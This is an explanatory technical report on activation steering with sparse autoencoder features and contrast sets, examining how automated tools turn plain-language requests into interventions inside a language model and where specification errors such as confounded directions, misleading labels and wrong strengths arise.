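# Specification errors when plain-language requests are turned into interventions inside a language model

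## How a sentence becomes a change inside a model

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic tool that turned the request "educational and accessible" into changes to the internal numbers of a small Llama model. The altered model answered about a quarter of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with two thirds for the unaltered model.

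A translator is an automated system that turns a plain-language request into a steering intervention. Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers fixed in training. It requires few resources, and anyone can undo it by switching it off. But the person who wrote the request can't directly see what intervention it became. Any difference between what the person asked for and what the intervention does is a specification error. For example, someone who asks for an educational tone isn't asking for wrong answers, so an intervention that also causes them has a specification error. The same person could instead have given the model the request as ordinary text. This is the prompting baseline, and a steering result means little unless it is compared with it.

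### Activations, features and labels

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers (about four thousand in Llama 3.1 8B). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one running list per token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. A change to the residual stream halfway up the stack therefore reaches every later layer.

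Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, inspected a random sample of 50 neurons (single units inside a layer) from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model, and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. A neuron or feature that has several unrelated meanings is called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that is nearly perpendicular to the others. A list of four thousand numbers has room for only four thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly so. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, a push along one also moves the activation slightly along many others. The interpretability company Goodfire acknowledged in *Understanding and Steering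 Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that this picture was still largely an intuition outside toy models, though the success of the technique built on it offers some support.

That technique is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f d_f$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $z_f$ is a non-negative number measuring how active that feature is on the token. Training penalizes both the gap between the sum and the true activation and the total size of the $z_f$. The second penalty pushes nearly all the $z_f$ to zero. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token. The sums accounted for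 at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct goes into an error term, which no feature describes.

After training, a feature is an unnamed entry in a table. A language model usually writes its feature label, a short description based on the texts that activate the feature most. For Llama 3 8B, Goodfire collected texts that activated a feature weakly as well as strongly and asked Claude what they had in common. The company then scored each label by whether a model could use it to tell a text that activates the feature from one that does not. This process examines what activates a feature but does not test how the feature affects the output.

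A label can be incomplete even as a description of the inputs that activate a feature. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occur on references to other monuments and tourist sights. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that, by Anthropic's scoring, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already noted that the largest activations matter most for behavior. This partly answers the objection, but steering often pushes a feature well past its strongest recorded activation, where there are no texts for a label to summarize.

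### Adding a direction, or clamping a feature

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_f$$

The number $\alpha$ is the coefficient. Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the manual for a public site where anyone can steer open models, gives this as the default method. A positive strength adds the feature and a negative one removes it. Instead of taking the direction from an SAE, a researcher can collect a contrast set, meaning texts that do and do not show the requested behavior, and take the difference between the two groups' average activations.

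Clamping instead fixes a feature at a set value $c$, whatever the text. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's sum and the error term, replaced $z_f$ with $c$ in the sum, put the error term back unchanged and let the later layers run. Because the sum is linear, this amounts to

$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\, d_f$$

so the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was. Suppose $z_f$ is 2 on one token and 0 on the next. Adding 30 takes the feature to 32 and then 30, whereas clamping at 30 gives 30 both times.

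Units of strength differ as well, so a "strength of 5" means a different intervention in each of three systems. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of a feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data and typically tried values from −10 to 10. Goodfire limited strength in its 2024 interface to between −1 and 1 times the maximum activation it had observed. Neuronpedia multiplies the vector directly by the strength.

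### From a bridge to a text box

Steering with SAE features reached a wide public in May 2024, when Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic made this change without hidden instructions or retraining. According to its *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would advise a user with ten dollars to spend to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. In the accompanying research, clamping the feature to ten times its maximum led the model to identify itself as the bridge. The researchers had found the feature and set its value themselves, and they wanted to show a fixation, so there was little to misspecify. That October, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a more systematic study of steering, focused on social biases. According to Sprejer and colleagues, the study found unpredictable off-target effects,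 which are changes in the model's internals or behavior beyond what was requested.

Goodfire had meanwhile released an interface for Llama 3 8B that let users turn labeled features up or down by hand. Its next product, Ember, added Auto Steer, which Goodfire said could find features and strengths "with just a short prompt". Auto Steer, the tool from the opening case, compares generated examples with and without the behavior and returns an edit set, which is a list of features with a value for each. Goodfire had deprecated the demonstration interface and the API by February 2026, but the design is generic, and experiments on it remain the most direct evidence of what happens when a sentence is the only input.

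### Five links and the error at each

Between the sentence and the behavior, a translator or the person using it has to do five things.

| Link | Specification error that can enter |
|---|---|
| Read the request | Misreading: the translator pursues a behavior the person did not mean |
| Choose a direction | Confounded direction: it carries something else that tends to accompany the behavior |
| Trust the label | False label: the description does not match what the feature does to the output |
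| Set the coefficient | Wrong strength: too little to matter, or enough to damage the text |
| Run the model | Wrong scope: the change acts on inputs or tokens the request never concerned |

Short requests are easy to misread. *Mind the Coherence Gap* gives "Be funny" and "answer like a lawyer" as typical steering queries, and Auto Steer requires only the query from its user. To grade outputs for "emotional and empathetic", Sprejer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini break the phrase into criteria. It assigned two points for expressing emotion, two for understanding the user's feelings and one for a warm tone. That reading is defensible, but a grieving user might want the understanding and warmth and find displays of emotion hard to bear. A translator that favored those displays would have misread the request before changing anything in the model.

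Choosing a direction means searching through many candidates. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) gave AI agents a concept and had each search a dictionary of 131,072 features in Gemma 2 9B for the one that best represented it. For the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a feature with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats. The feature also reached 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter", so it was tracking the letters "cat", and the agent rejected it. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature that represented reports of clinical symptoms, found one that reached 70 on a medical history containing no symptoms. The agent dismissed this reading as negligible and submitted the feature, which actually represented the format of clinical documents. When the researchers steered Gemma with that feature and asked it to introduce itself, the model produced a rambling patient history.

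A translator may select features by contrast without consulting their labels, but the person checking the edit set has little else to go on. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show why relying on labels is risky. One Gemma 2 feature activates strongly on the word "primary", and a label describing it that way would be accurate. Steering with it at low and medium strength had no visible effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". Another feature promotes the word "hair" in the output, although none of the tokens that most activate it are hair words. Steering with it at the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues call the first an input feature and the second an output feature, and find that a feature is rarely both.

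A label can also be accurate at only some coefficients. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that varying the coefficient on a direction labeled "AI self-disclaimer" in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, produced a second, equally coherent kind of text.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features beyond their observed range to get interesting results, but at around a hundred times the observed maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as a single token repeated endlessly. The useful strength varied from feature to feature. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports the same variation in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models of up to 9 billion parameters, and notes that finding the right strength for each feature currently takes a sweep of trial interventions.

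The damage is also not always obvious. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire steered the model toward pirate speech and asked it about the Andromeda Galaxy. The style took hold fully at a strength of about 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, at 1 many were wrong and expressed in knots and other nautical units, and at 1.4 every factual claim was false. The language model grading the answers for coherence and piracy kept giving them high marks.

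The last step, deciding when an edit applies, gets less attention than the others. Templeton and colleagues applied their clamps to every input and at every token position, which suits a demonstration. But someone who asks for more empathy usually wants it in particular situations, such as when a user is in distress, and an unconditional edit acts just as strongly when the model is doing long division. For this reason, Goodfire recommended combining edits with conditions in its *Auto Steer* documentation. It also recommended testing edits before use.

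Bad output alone is not enough to tell which link failed. Sprejer and colleagues ran Auto Steer only at its default strength, and they acknowledge that the loss of accuracy may be specific to that setting. The features could equally be the cause. But accuracy stayed intact when the same requests were given as ordinary prompts, so the loss came from the intervention, not from the requested behaviors themselves.

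### When the choice was right and the method still fails

An intervention can fail to produce the requested behavior even when the request is clear, the feature is the right one, and its strength is well chosen. Better wording or a better search for features cannot fix this, because it is a limit of the method.

The benchmark of Tan and colleagues gives some idea of the gap between detecting a concept and steering with it. They tested features chosen by agents and reference features chosen by experts. The experts' features separated texts with the concept from texts without it almost perfectly, scoring 98.92 out of 100, but steering with them scored only 57.75 out of 100. The steering score measures how much more of the concept a judge found in the steered text than in unsteered text or text steered along a random direction, whichever had more. The best agent's features scored 31.47 on steering.

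That shortfall is not entirely due to the method. The experts' features kept a fixed reference strength, while the researchers calibrated the strength of the agents' alternatives on trial prompts. The experts' choice was also not always the best available. For Portuguese, a feature submitted by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol steered slightly better (88.75 against 85). The figures come from two layers of one 9-billion-parameter model, and larger models may behave differently.

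Goodfire also found that changing some features in Llama 3 8B reliably affected the model's behavior, while changing others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The company conjectured that a model may build up a concept over several layers. An SAE trained at one layer would then capture only part of the direction, and later layers would compute the rest as if nobody had intervened. Suppressing a behavior was harder than inducing one and often required setting several near-duplicate features to negative values at once. That last case is borderline, because an edit set that includes only one of the duplicates is a specification error if adding the others would have worked.

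Telling the two kinds of failure apart requires varying the links separately, by sweeping the coefficient, substituting other candidate features, and trying the prompting baseline. If a plain instruction produces the behavior but no available feature does at any strength, the problem is in the SAE or in steering itself, and rewording the request for the translator will not fix it.

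## Stating what the request requires and what must stay the same

Rewording does help when the problem is in the request itself. A request of two or three words leaves open which meaning the person intended, when the change should apply, how strong it should be, and what must stay the same. Someone who types "be concise" may want fewer words or fewer digressions, in every answer or only in casual chat, and presumably wants the facts left intact. A human assistant could ask about these details, but a translator that works from the query alone has to fill them in with defaults.

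How much change a request requires depends on how the model already behaves, so that behavior has to be measured first. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored replies from 0 to 100 for ten personality traits. Before steering, the replies averaged 90.8 for compassion and 45.4 for being outgoing, so the compassion score could rise by only about nine points, while the outgoing score could rise by nearly 55. When Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer on exam questions, the unsteered answers already scored 4.9 out of 5 for professionalism, so steering for a professional tone could improve them little and could still cause side effects.

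### Splitting the request into criteria

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, devised a way to grade how well models follow instructions, and it works equally well for writing a request down. They split each instruction into yes-or-no questions. "Make a questionnaire to help hotel guests write hotel reviews" becomes three: whether the text is a questionnaire, whether it is designed for hotel guests, and whether it would help them write reviews. A longer instruction, for ten one-sentence reviews and a summary, becomes eight. The score, which they call the decomposed requirements following ratio, is the share of questions that get a yes:

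$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of questions for instruction $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the output satisfies question $j$ and 0 otherwise. If one output satisfies two of its three questions and another satisfies seven of its eight, their combined score is 9/11, or 0.82. Near misses count as failures, so a single review that runs to two sentences makes the answer no.

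Three experts graded the same outputs both with these questions and with an overall mark from 1 to 5. They agreed more when they used the questions, particularly on complicated instructions. Splitting an instruction into questions doesn't remove vagueness, though. Qin and colleagues point out that people would struggle to agree on what "helpful" means in the third hotel question. Steering requests consist almost entirely of words like that.

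To adapt the method to steering, Sprejer and colleagues added weights, such as the points GPT-4o-mini assigned for "emotional and empathetic". For "persuasive and socially influential", GPT-4o-mini assigned two points for a clear argument, two for appeal to the audience and one for confidence. An answer with a clear argument, a partly effective appeal and a confident tone therefore earns 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points out of 5.

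None of those criteria measures truth, so a false answer could earn all five points. The researchers deliberately had GPT-4o-mini ignore safety, ethics and anything else outside the request, and they measured coherence and accuracy separately. Separate measures make sense because in a weighted sum, a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. If accuracy were a sixth point, a model could lose it, gain two points for audience appeal and score higher overall. Whatever must stay the same therefore needs its own limit outside the sum, and anyone who reuses only the scoring prompt won't have one.

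### What the examples add to the words

A judge uses the criteria to evaluate the output, but they don't determine the steering direction. In contrastive steering, the direction comes from the contrast set, whether a person assembled it or, as with Auto Steer, the translator wrote its own. Subtracting one side's average from the other's cancels whatever the two sides have in common.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, gives a small example of why the second side matters. Xie ran prompts through Gemma 2 9B with and without an instruction to answer in lowercase, and listed the five most active SAE features on the last token in each case. Three features appeared in both lists, including one for API requests in code and one for health terminology. Someone who looked only at the prompts with the instruction could easily have picked one of those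 three as the lowercase feature.

What doesn't cancel is every consistent difference, wanted or not. Suppose, as a simplification, that each property $k$ of a text adds its own direction $u_k$ to the activation. If the property occurs in a share $p_k^+$ of the texts on one side and $p_k^-$ on the other, then

$$v \approx \sum_k (p_k^+ - p_k^-)\, u_k$$

The requested behavior is only one term in this sum. Any other property that is more common on one side contributes in the same way, in proportion to how much more common it is.

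Suppose someone wants a model to be concise, and pairs 100 long answers about medicines and cleaning products with 100 short answers to the same questions. Ninety of the long answers contain a safety warning, such as not to mix the product with bleach, but only ten of the short ones do, because the warning was the easiest thing to cut. The difference in the share of answers with a warning is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, nearly as large as the gap for length. Adding the direction computed from these pairs shortens answers and also makes warnings less likely, even in answers that were already short. A judge who grades only for concision will not notice the missing warnings.

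Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a topic confound to measure how much it harms steering. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that gives each output a single score from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. For each concept, they built one direction from examples with a natural mix of topics and another from the same number of examples, about 90 percent of them on a single topic. The cosine similarity between the skewed direction and the topic's own direction reached 0.849, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The steering score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed one. It recovered to 0.583 when they removed the topic component, so the skewed direction had contained the concept along with a larger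 topic component.

Deleting a component requires knowing what it is, but Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that needs no topic labels. It keeps the parts of the direction along which the target concept's examples stand out and discards those along which examples of other concepts vary more. On the skewed data it scored 0.543. But it can suppress only what varies among the other concepts. In the example of the missing warnings, it would probably not fix the fault unless some other concept in the collection also had examples with and without warnings.

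Confounds can also arise by accident. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that judged every statement to follow from its premise. This was correct for "if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice" but wrong for "if Alice is married to Bob, Alice is married to Alice". They built a direction from the difference between the model's successes and failures. But succeeding on the contradictory statements was almost the same as answering "contradiction", and the direction turned out mainly to push the model toward that label. Applying it only to the contradictions raised accuracy to 100 percent, while applying it to rules the model already handled lowered accuracy from 99.6 to 40.4 percent.

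A trivia test would have missed this damage, because trivia questions never call for the label. The tasks to protect therefore include those closest to the requested behavior, which use the same kinds of answer and which the model already does well. The 1-billion-parameter model is far smaller than the models in wide use, and a weaker intervention might have done less harm, but the check takes little work at any model size.

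### From a trait description to a direction

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the writing of contrast sets. Feng and colleagues reused their pipeline.

1. A person supplies a trait and a short description of it.
2. A large language model writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it. The same model writes forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a rubric for scoring it from 0 to 100.
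3. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The pipeline averages the residual stream activations over each group of responses and subtracts one average from the other.
4. The researchers steer with the result on the remaining questions, and a judge model (GPT-4.1-mini) applies the rubric. They keep the direction from the layer that works best.

Holding back half of the questions shows whether a direction works only on the questions it came from. This check can't catch a misreading of the description, because one model uses that description to write the prompts, the questions and the rubric. If the model takes "compassionate" to mean agreeing with the user, the direction will produce agreement and the rubric will score it highly.

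The description therefore needs as much care as the method. Feng and colleagues include being cooperative and trusting in their description of compassion, but someone who asks for a compassionate model may not want those traits. Which model writes the prompts matters less. Directions for Llama 3 8B scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts and 8.93 when a Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters did.

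Even well-written prompts bring associations with them. For example, the directions for "nervous" and "careless" point partly the same way. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because writers often describe anxious people as distracted or clumsy.

### Which text, and which token

The pipeline reads activations from the model's responses, which is one of several options. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only the text and token positions they took activations from. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of target: mentioning a given thing, adopting a style, refusing, and talking nonsense. They counted an output as a success if it showed the target behavior and was still readable.

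| Text the model read | Success rate, last token | Success rate, average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

For a given position, the weakest rows are mostly those where the text already shows the behavior. Ye and colleagues explain that the activation just before an answer begins reflects what the model is about to do, whereas later activations largely reflect what the text already contains. They tested this on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. For the word "big", activations taken just before the answer "small" steered the model far better than activations taken from text that included "small".

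The direction may not come from the examples a reviewer reads. If a translator takes activations at the last token of the prompt, the contrast is between two instructions, and the confounds are whatever the model associates with them. If the model tends to omit warnings when asked to be concise, the direction could include that tendency, however carefully a person wrote the sample answers.

Ye and colleagues improved on their best sources by matching the positive and negative prompts more closely. From each prompt that set up the behavior, they subtracted one with the same final question and the same opening words of the reply, but without the instruction and examples that called for the behavior. With directions built by averaging, success in Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.601 with ordinary negative examples to 0.863 with the matched ones.

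Each of these rates is the best found in a search over layers and strengths, so a single setting chosen in advance would do worse. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion for a few persona traits. The persona pipeline reads from responses with the system prompt still in context, a setup that none of the six conditions reproduces exactly. Trying both seems safest for a new request.

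### Whether the pairs agree

A contrast set can also reveal trouble before anyone steers with it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, took the activation difference $\delta_i$ for each of $N$ pairs and compared it with the overall direction $v$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\delta_i, v)$$

In tests of Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behavior, steering had larger effects and backfired less often where the pairs of examples agreed. Steering backfired, making the desired answer less likely, on roughly a third of test questions, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behavior. Low agreement suggests that the request doesn't correspond to one direction in the model, or that the examples mix several senses of the request.

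High agreement is weaker evidence. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the work, found that adding an instruction to the prompts made the pairs agree much more without making steering more reliable, presumably because every pair then shared the difference between the two instructions. A confound can have the same effect. For example, if nearly all the short answers lack warnings, that shared difference also raises agreement between the pairs.

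In the thesis, about 150 pairs were enough to get a stable direction in most of the 36 sets. Both studies tested only multiple-choice answers from one older model, and Braun and colleagues say that other models and more open-ended text still need testing.

### Hard negatives

Agreement among the pairs can't show which property they agree on. To identify it, the contrast set needs hard negatives, which are texts that closely resemble examples of the target property but lack it. Tan and colleagues use English text about Portuguese as a hard negative for the concept of Portuguese text. If one side of a contrast set holds Portuguese articles about Lisbon and the other holds English articles about the weather, the difference could be the language or the subject. If the negative side instead holds English articles about Lisbon and about Portuguese grammar, the subject occurs on both sides and largely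 cancels, which leaves the language.

The same remedy works for the concise answers. The person adds short answers that keep the warning and long answers without one, until warnings are equally common in short and long answers and their term in the sum is zero. Each hard negative removes only a confusion that someone anticipated, which is a good reason to write down what must stay the same before collecting examples.

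### A specification for "more reassuring"

Suppose a medical helpline uses a language model to answer messages, and its manager asks for it to be "more reassuring". The case and its numbers are invented. The first half of a written specification states precisely what the manager wants.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Intended sense | Callers feel heard and know what to do next. Telling them that nothing is wrong is not the aim. |
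| Desired change | A reply earns up to 5 points: 1 for acknowledging the worry, 2 for a clear next step, 1 for warm wording, and 1 for giving true grounds for calm or, if there are none, inventing none. The average rises from 2.6 to at least 3.6. |
| Scope | Replies to messages that express worry about a symptom. Bookings, opening hours and emergencies are outside it. |

The second half lists what must stay the same. Each tolerance compares the steered model with the unsteered one on the same messages.

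| Must stay the same | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| Advice to call an ambulance | Not lost in any of 600 emergency messages |
| Urgency of other advice (home care, routine appointment, same-day appointment) | Same level in at least 98 percent of replies, and less urgent in at most 0.5 percent |
| Warning signs to watch for | Still present in at least 99 percent of the replies that had them |
| Doses and other medical facts | Accuracy falls by at most 1 percentage point |
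| Admissions of uncertainty | Still present in at least 95 percent of the replies that had them |
| Tone outside the scope | Average score moves by at most 0.2 points |

Emergencies appear in the second table even though they are outside the scope, because the mechanism that controls when the edit applies can fail. The number of messages tested matters as much as finding zero failures. If steering removed the ambulance advice in 0.5 percent of emergencies, the chance of seeing no failures in 600 messages would be $0.995^{600}$, or about 5 percent. Seeing none therefore makes a failure rate above 0.5 percent unlikely, if the test messages resemble real ones. With only 60 messages, it would make only rates above about 5 percent unlikely.

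The specification also shows which examples the contrast set needs. A calm reply that sends a caller with a swollen, painful calf to a same-day appointment belongs with the reassuring examples, while a warm reply that tells the same caller it's probably just a strain belongs in the opposite group.

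## How automated systems choose the intervention

The helpline's specification defines "more reassuring," but most translators accept only a sentence and have to find an intervention on their own. Some search the feature labels for descriptions that match the request. Others compare texts with and without the behavior and pick the features that distinguish them. The newest translators generate a change to the activations directly from the request, without using labeled features. Depending on the translator, a person can read anything from a short list of labels and values to only the request itself before running the intervention.

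### Searching the labels

Semantic search ranks feature labels by how close they are in meaning to the request, so a search for "funny" can return a feature labeled "jokes and punchlines". A person or a language model then picks features from the list and sets a value for each one. Goodfire's *Quickstart* for Ember lists this search as an alternative to Auto Steer.

Sprejer, first author on the later study that tested Auto Steer on exam questions, ran a small pilot of label search in January 2025. For each of ten goals, such as "be professional" and "be creative", the search returned the ten best-matching features, and Llama 3.3 70B chose three of them and set their strengths. Sprejer compared the result with Auto Steer, with the request added to the end of the prompt, with Auto Steer and the added request together, and with no intervention. Each goal had 30 prompts, of which twenty were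 on general subjects, five suited the goal and five made it hard to meet. GPT-4o-mini graded the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B for coherence and behavior, each from 1 to 5, with a 3 for behavior meaning no change.

On the larger model, choosing features by label generally scored higher than Auto Steer on both behavior and coherence. The plain prompt mostly matched or beat both methods at producing the behavior, and it did not reduce coherence, whereas Auto Steer reduced it by about 0.6 points. Adding Auto Steer to the prompt produced the strongest behavior, with a gain of about 0.4 points, but coherence fell as it had with Auto Steer alone.

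This doesn't establish that labels are a better guide than examples. The two methods also set the strengths differently, so the label method may have done better because its interventions were weaker. Sprejer chose the goals arbitrarily, did the work in about a week, and treats the numbers as a rough indication.

In the pilot, when Sprejer steered a model to be more creative and asked for a story about a magical forest, the model kept repeating words about the goal, such as "ideas" and "creative". A plausible cause is that a feature for talk about creativity and a feature for creative writing can have almost the same label. The risk of this error is especially high in label search, which can't distinguish the two features because "be creative" matches a discussion of creativity at least as well as it matches an inventive story.

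The list can also have gaps. Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior, though safety researchers could ask for access to them. The filter makes misuse harder, but it also affects harmless requests. Someone who wants a model to be less hostile might need to turn down the hostility feature. If the filter has removed it, the search will presumably return the next-best labels, with no sign that a better match existed.

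#### Letting test results set the values

A language model that reads ten labels has no evidence about what the features do. In *Optimized Semantic Steering via Sparse Autoencoder Adapters*, Farhang, Erickson and Yue tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer a given type of question more accurately. They used labels only to narrow the set of candidate features and based the remaining choices on measured performance.

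1. Claude Sonnet 4 read 24 example questions with their answers and wrote ten concepts that should help, phrased as advice on how to think.
2. Label search found the two closest features for each concept, out of a dictionary of 65,536 features less those removed for toxicity. That made twenty features.
3. An optimizer tried out values for the twenty features together. It measured accuracy on up to 500 training questions, used the result to choose the next set of values, and repeated this 100 times.
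4. The researchers kept the three best sets and tested them on new questions.

In the notation used for steering earlier, the intervention is a weighted sum of the twenty directions:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i=1}^{20} \alpha_i d_i, \qquad -0.3 \le \alpha_i \le 0.3$$

With 100 attempts and twenty adjustable values, an optimizer can by luck find a combination that works on 500 questions. Farhang and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with twenty features chosen at random. On commonsense questions, the features chosen by label generalized much better to new questions than the random ones. On a test of logical inference, two of the three variants beat the unsteered model. The gain in classifying product reviews was small, probably because the model was already within a percentage point of the stronger GPT-4.1-mini on that task. The commonsense variants, tuned only on English, also improved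 answers in Portuguese and helped somewhat in Japanese and Chinese.

The comparison with random features is evidence that the labels as a group carry some information about how features affect the output, but it does not show that any particular label is accurate. The optimizer can set a feature's value near zero, which discards the feature, or below zero, which reverses it. If it gave −0.25 to a feature labeled "careful step-by-step reasoning", accuracy might rise, but the label would be a poor description of why. Anyone can spot such a value before the model is used, because the whole intervention is a list of twenty labels with a number beside each.

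The method also needs a set of correct answers. Tuning used up to 50,000 graded answers per task, but a request such as "more reassuring" has no correct answers to grade against. A judge model could supply scores instead, but the optimizer would then have 100 attempts to find an intervention that scores well because of the judge's errors. Farhang and colleagues tested one small model with one SAE, and they measured accuracy on the target tasks but not side effects elsewhere.

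### Comparing examples

Auto Steer starts from examples. Goodfire documented four steps:

1. Generate examples of text with and without the desired behavior.
2. Identify the features that best distinguish the two groups.
3. Determine a value for each feature that will encourage the behavior.
4. Return the features and values as a set of edits to apply to the model.

The description leaves open how the tool scores features in the second step and what it optimizes in the third. The simplest possible score is the difference between a feature's average activation on texts with the behavior and its average on texts without it:

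$$s_f = \bar{z}_f^{\,+} - \bar{z}_f^{\,-}$$

Suppose someone asks for concise answers and the translator's own examples have the fault described earlier, where the short answers leave out safety warnings. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Feature label | Average, concise texts | Average, long texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, direct answers | 1.8 | 0.2 | +1.6 |
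| Safety warnings | 0.3 | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Numbered lists | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

A tool that keeps the two largest differences, whatever their sign, will turn up short answers and turn down safety warnings. The safety-warning confound is as strong as it would be in a direction made by subtracting average activations, but here it has its own row in the edit set, so a reviewer can delete it before anyone talks to the model. In the subtracted direction, the same component would be spread over about four thousand unlabeled numbers. Being able to find and remove a confound this way is the main advantage of working with features, but it depends on correct labels. If the safety-warning feature were labeled "long sentences", turning it down would look like what the user had asked for.

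Ember made edit sets easy to examine. Users could save the altered model's settings as a plain text file and list the features active at each token of a conversation. But the documented output of Auto Steer doesn't include the examples from the first step, which show how the translator interpreted the request. If every "reassuring" example calms the caller by saying that the symptom is nothing serious, the translator has misread the request, and the user doesn't see the examples that would reveal it.

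Users could avoid this by supplying both groups of texts themselves, through a function called contrastive search. Goodfire also let them add a text query to rerank the features the search found, presumably by comparing the query with the labels. For the concise answers, a query such as "brevity" would probably push the safety feature down the list and out of the edit set. It could also push down a feature that matters for brevity but has an unhelpful label, so reranking brings back the weaknesses of label search.

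Ember could also automate the choice of when an edit applies. Given the word "pirates" and how many features to use, it could choose the features and threshold that defined the condition. It then applied an edit, such as turning up jokes, only when the condition held. Generating the condition is a second translation from words to features, and it can fail separately from the first. A condition generated from "worried callers" might respond to anxious wording and miss someone who describes chest pain in a flat tone.

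A readable edit set is not necessarily a safe one, as the loss of accuracy under Auto Steer showed.

#### From Auto Steer to Silico

According to February 2026 notices on its first Llama 3 post and its later post on Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire deprecated the demonstration interface and the API. The notices do not cover the underlying SAEs, which Goodfire released openly in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. This release allowed Farhang and colleagues to use the SAE for the 8-billion-parameter model. Anyone with a copy can build a similar translator, but has to work out the undocumented details of the second and third steps.

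Goodfire's current product, Silico, has a different purpose. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, it combines a workspace for training and debugging models with an agent that plans and runs experiments, returns the results and learns over time. Silico breaks a model down into features to check whether its predictions rest on real understanding or on spurious correlations, and looks for internal problems such as undertraining. A developer can then change the training data, the training objective or the architecture. Goodfire's *Request early access to Silico* calls the product "an AI scientist for model R&D". Silico began as an internal tool and costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the introduction to an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam.

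Auto Steer turned a single sentence into a set of edits. With Silico, an agent investigates first, and the remedy may be retraining the model, which takes more work than switching off an edit. An agent that runs experiments can reject a bad feature, as Claude Opus 5 did with a "cat" feature that responded to "Copycat killer". Goodfire's product page gives no figures for how reliably Silico's agent rejects bad features.

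### Generating a direction from the request

A translator can also learn the whole conversion from examples of requests and suitable replies. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) did this in *HYPERSTEER* with a hypernetwork, a network whose output becomes part of another network's computation. Their translator, HyperSteer, generates a new steering vector for each combination of request and prompt.

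Take the request "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and the prompt "Explain how to sort lists of numbers". The hypernetwork, a copy of Gemma 2 without its last layers, reads the request. Meanwhile an unaltered Gemma 2 reads the prompt. At each of its layers, the hypernetwork also draws on Gemma's residual stream through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one sequence of activations pick out relevant information from another. A small final network turns the hypernetwork's activation at the last token of the request into a vector, and the system adds that vector to Gemma's residual stream at layer 20, at every token position:

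$$h' = h + \Delta(s, x)$$

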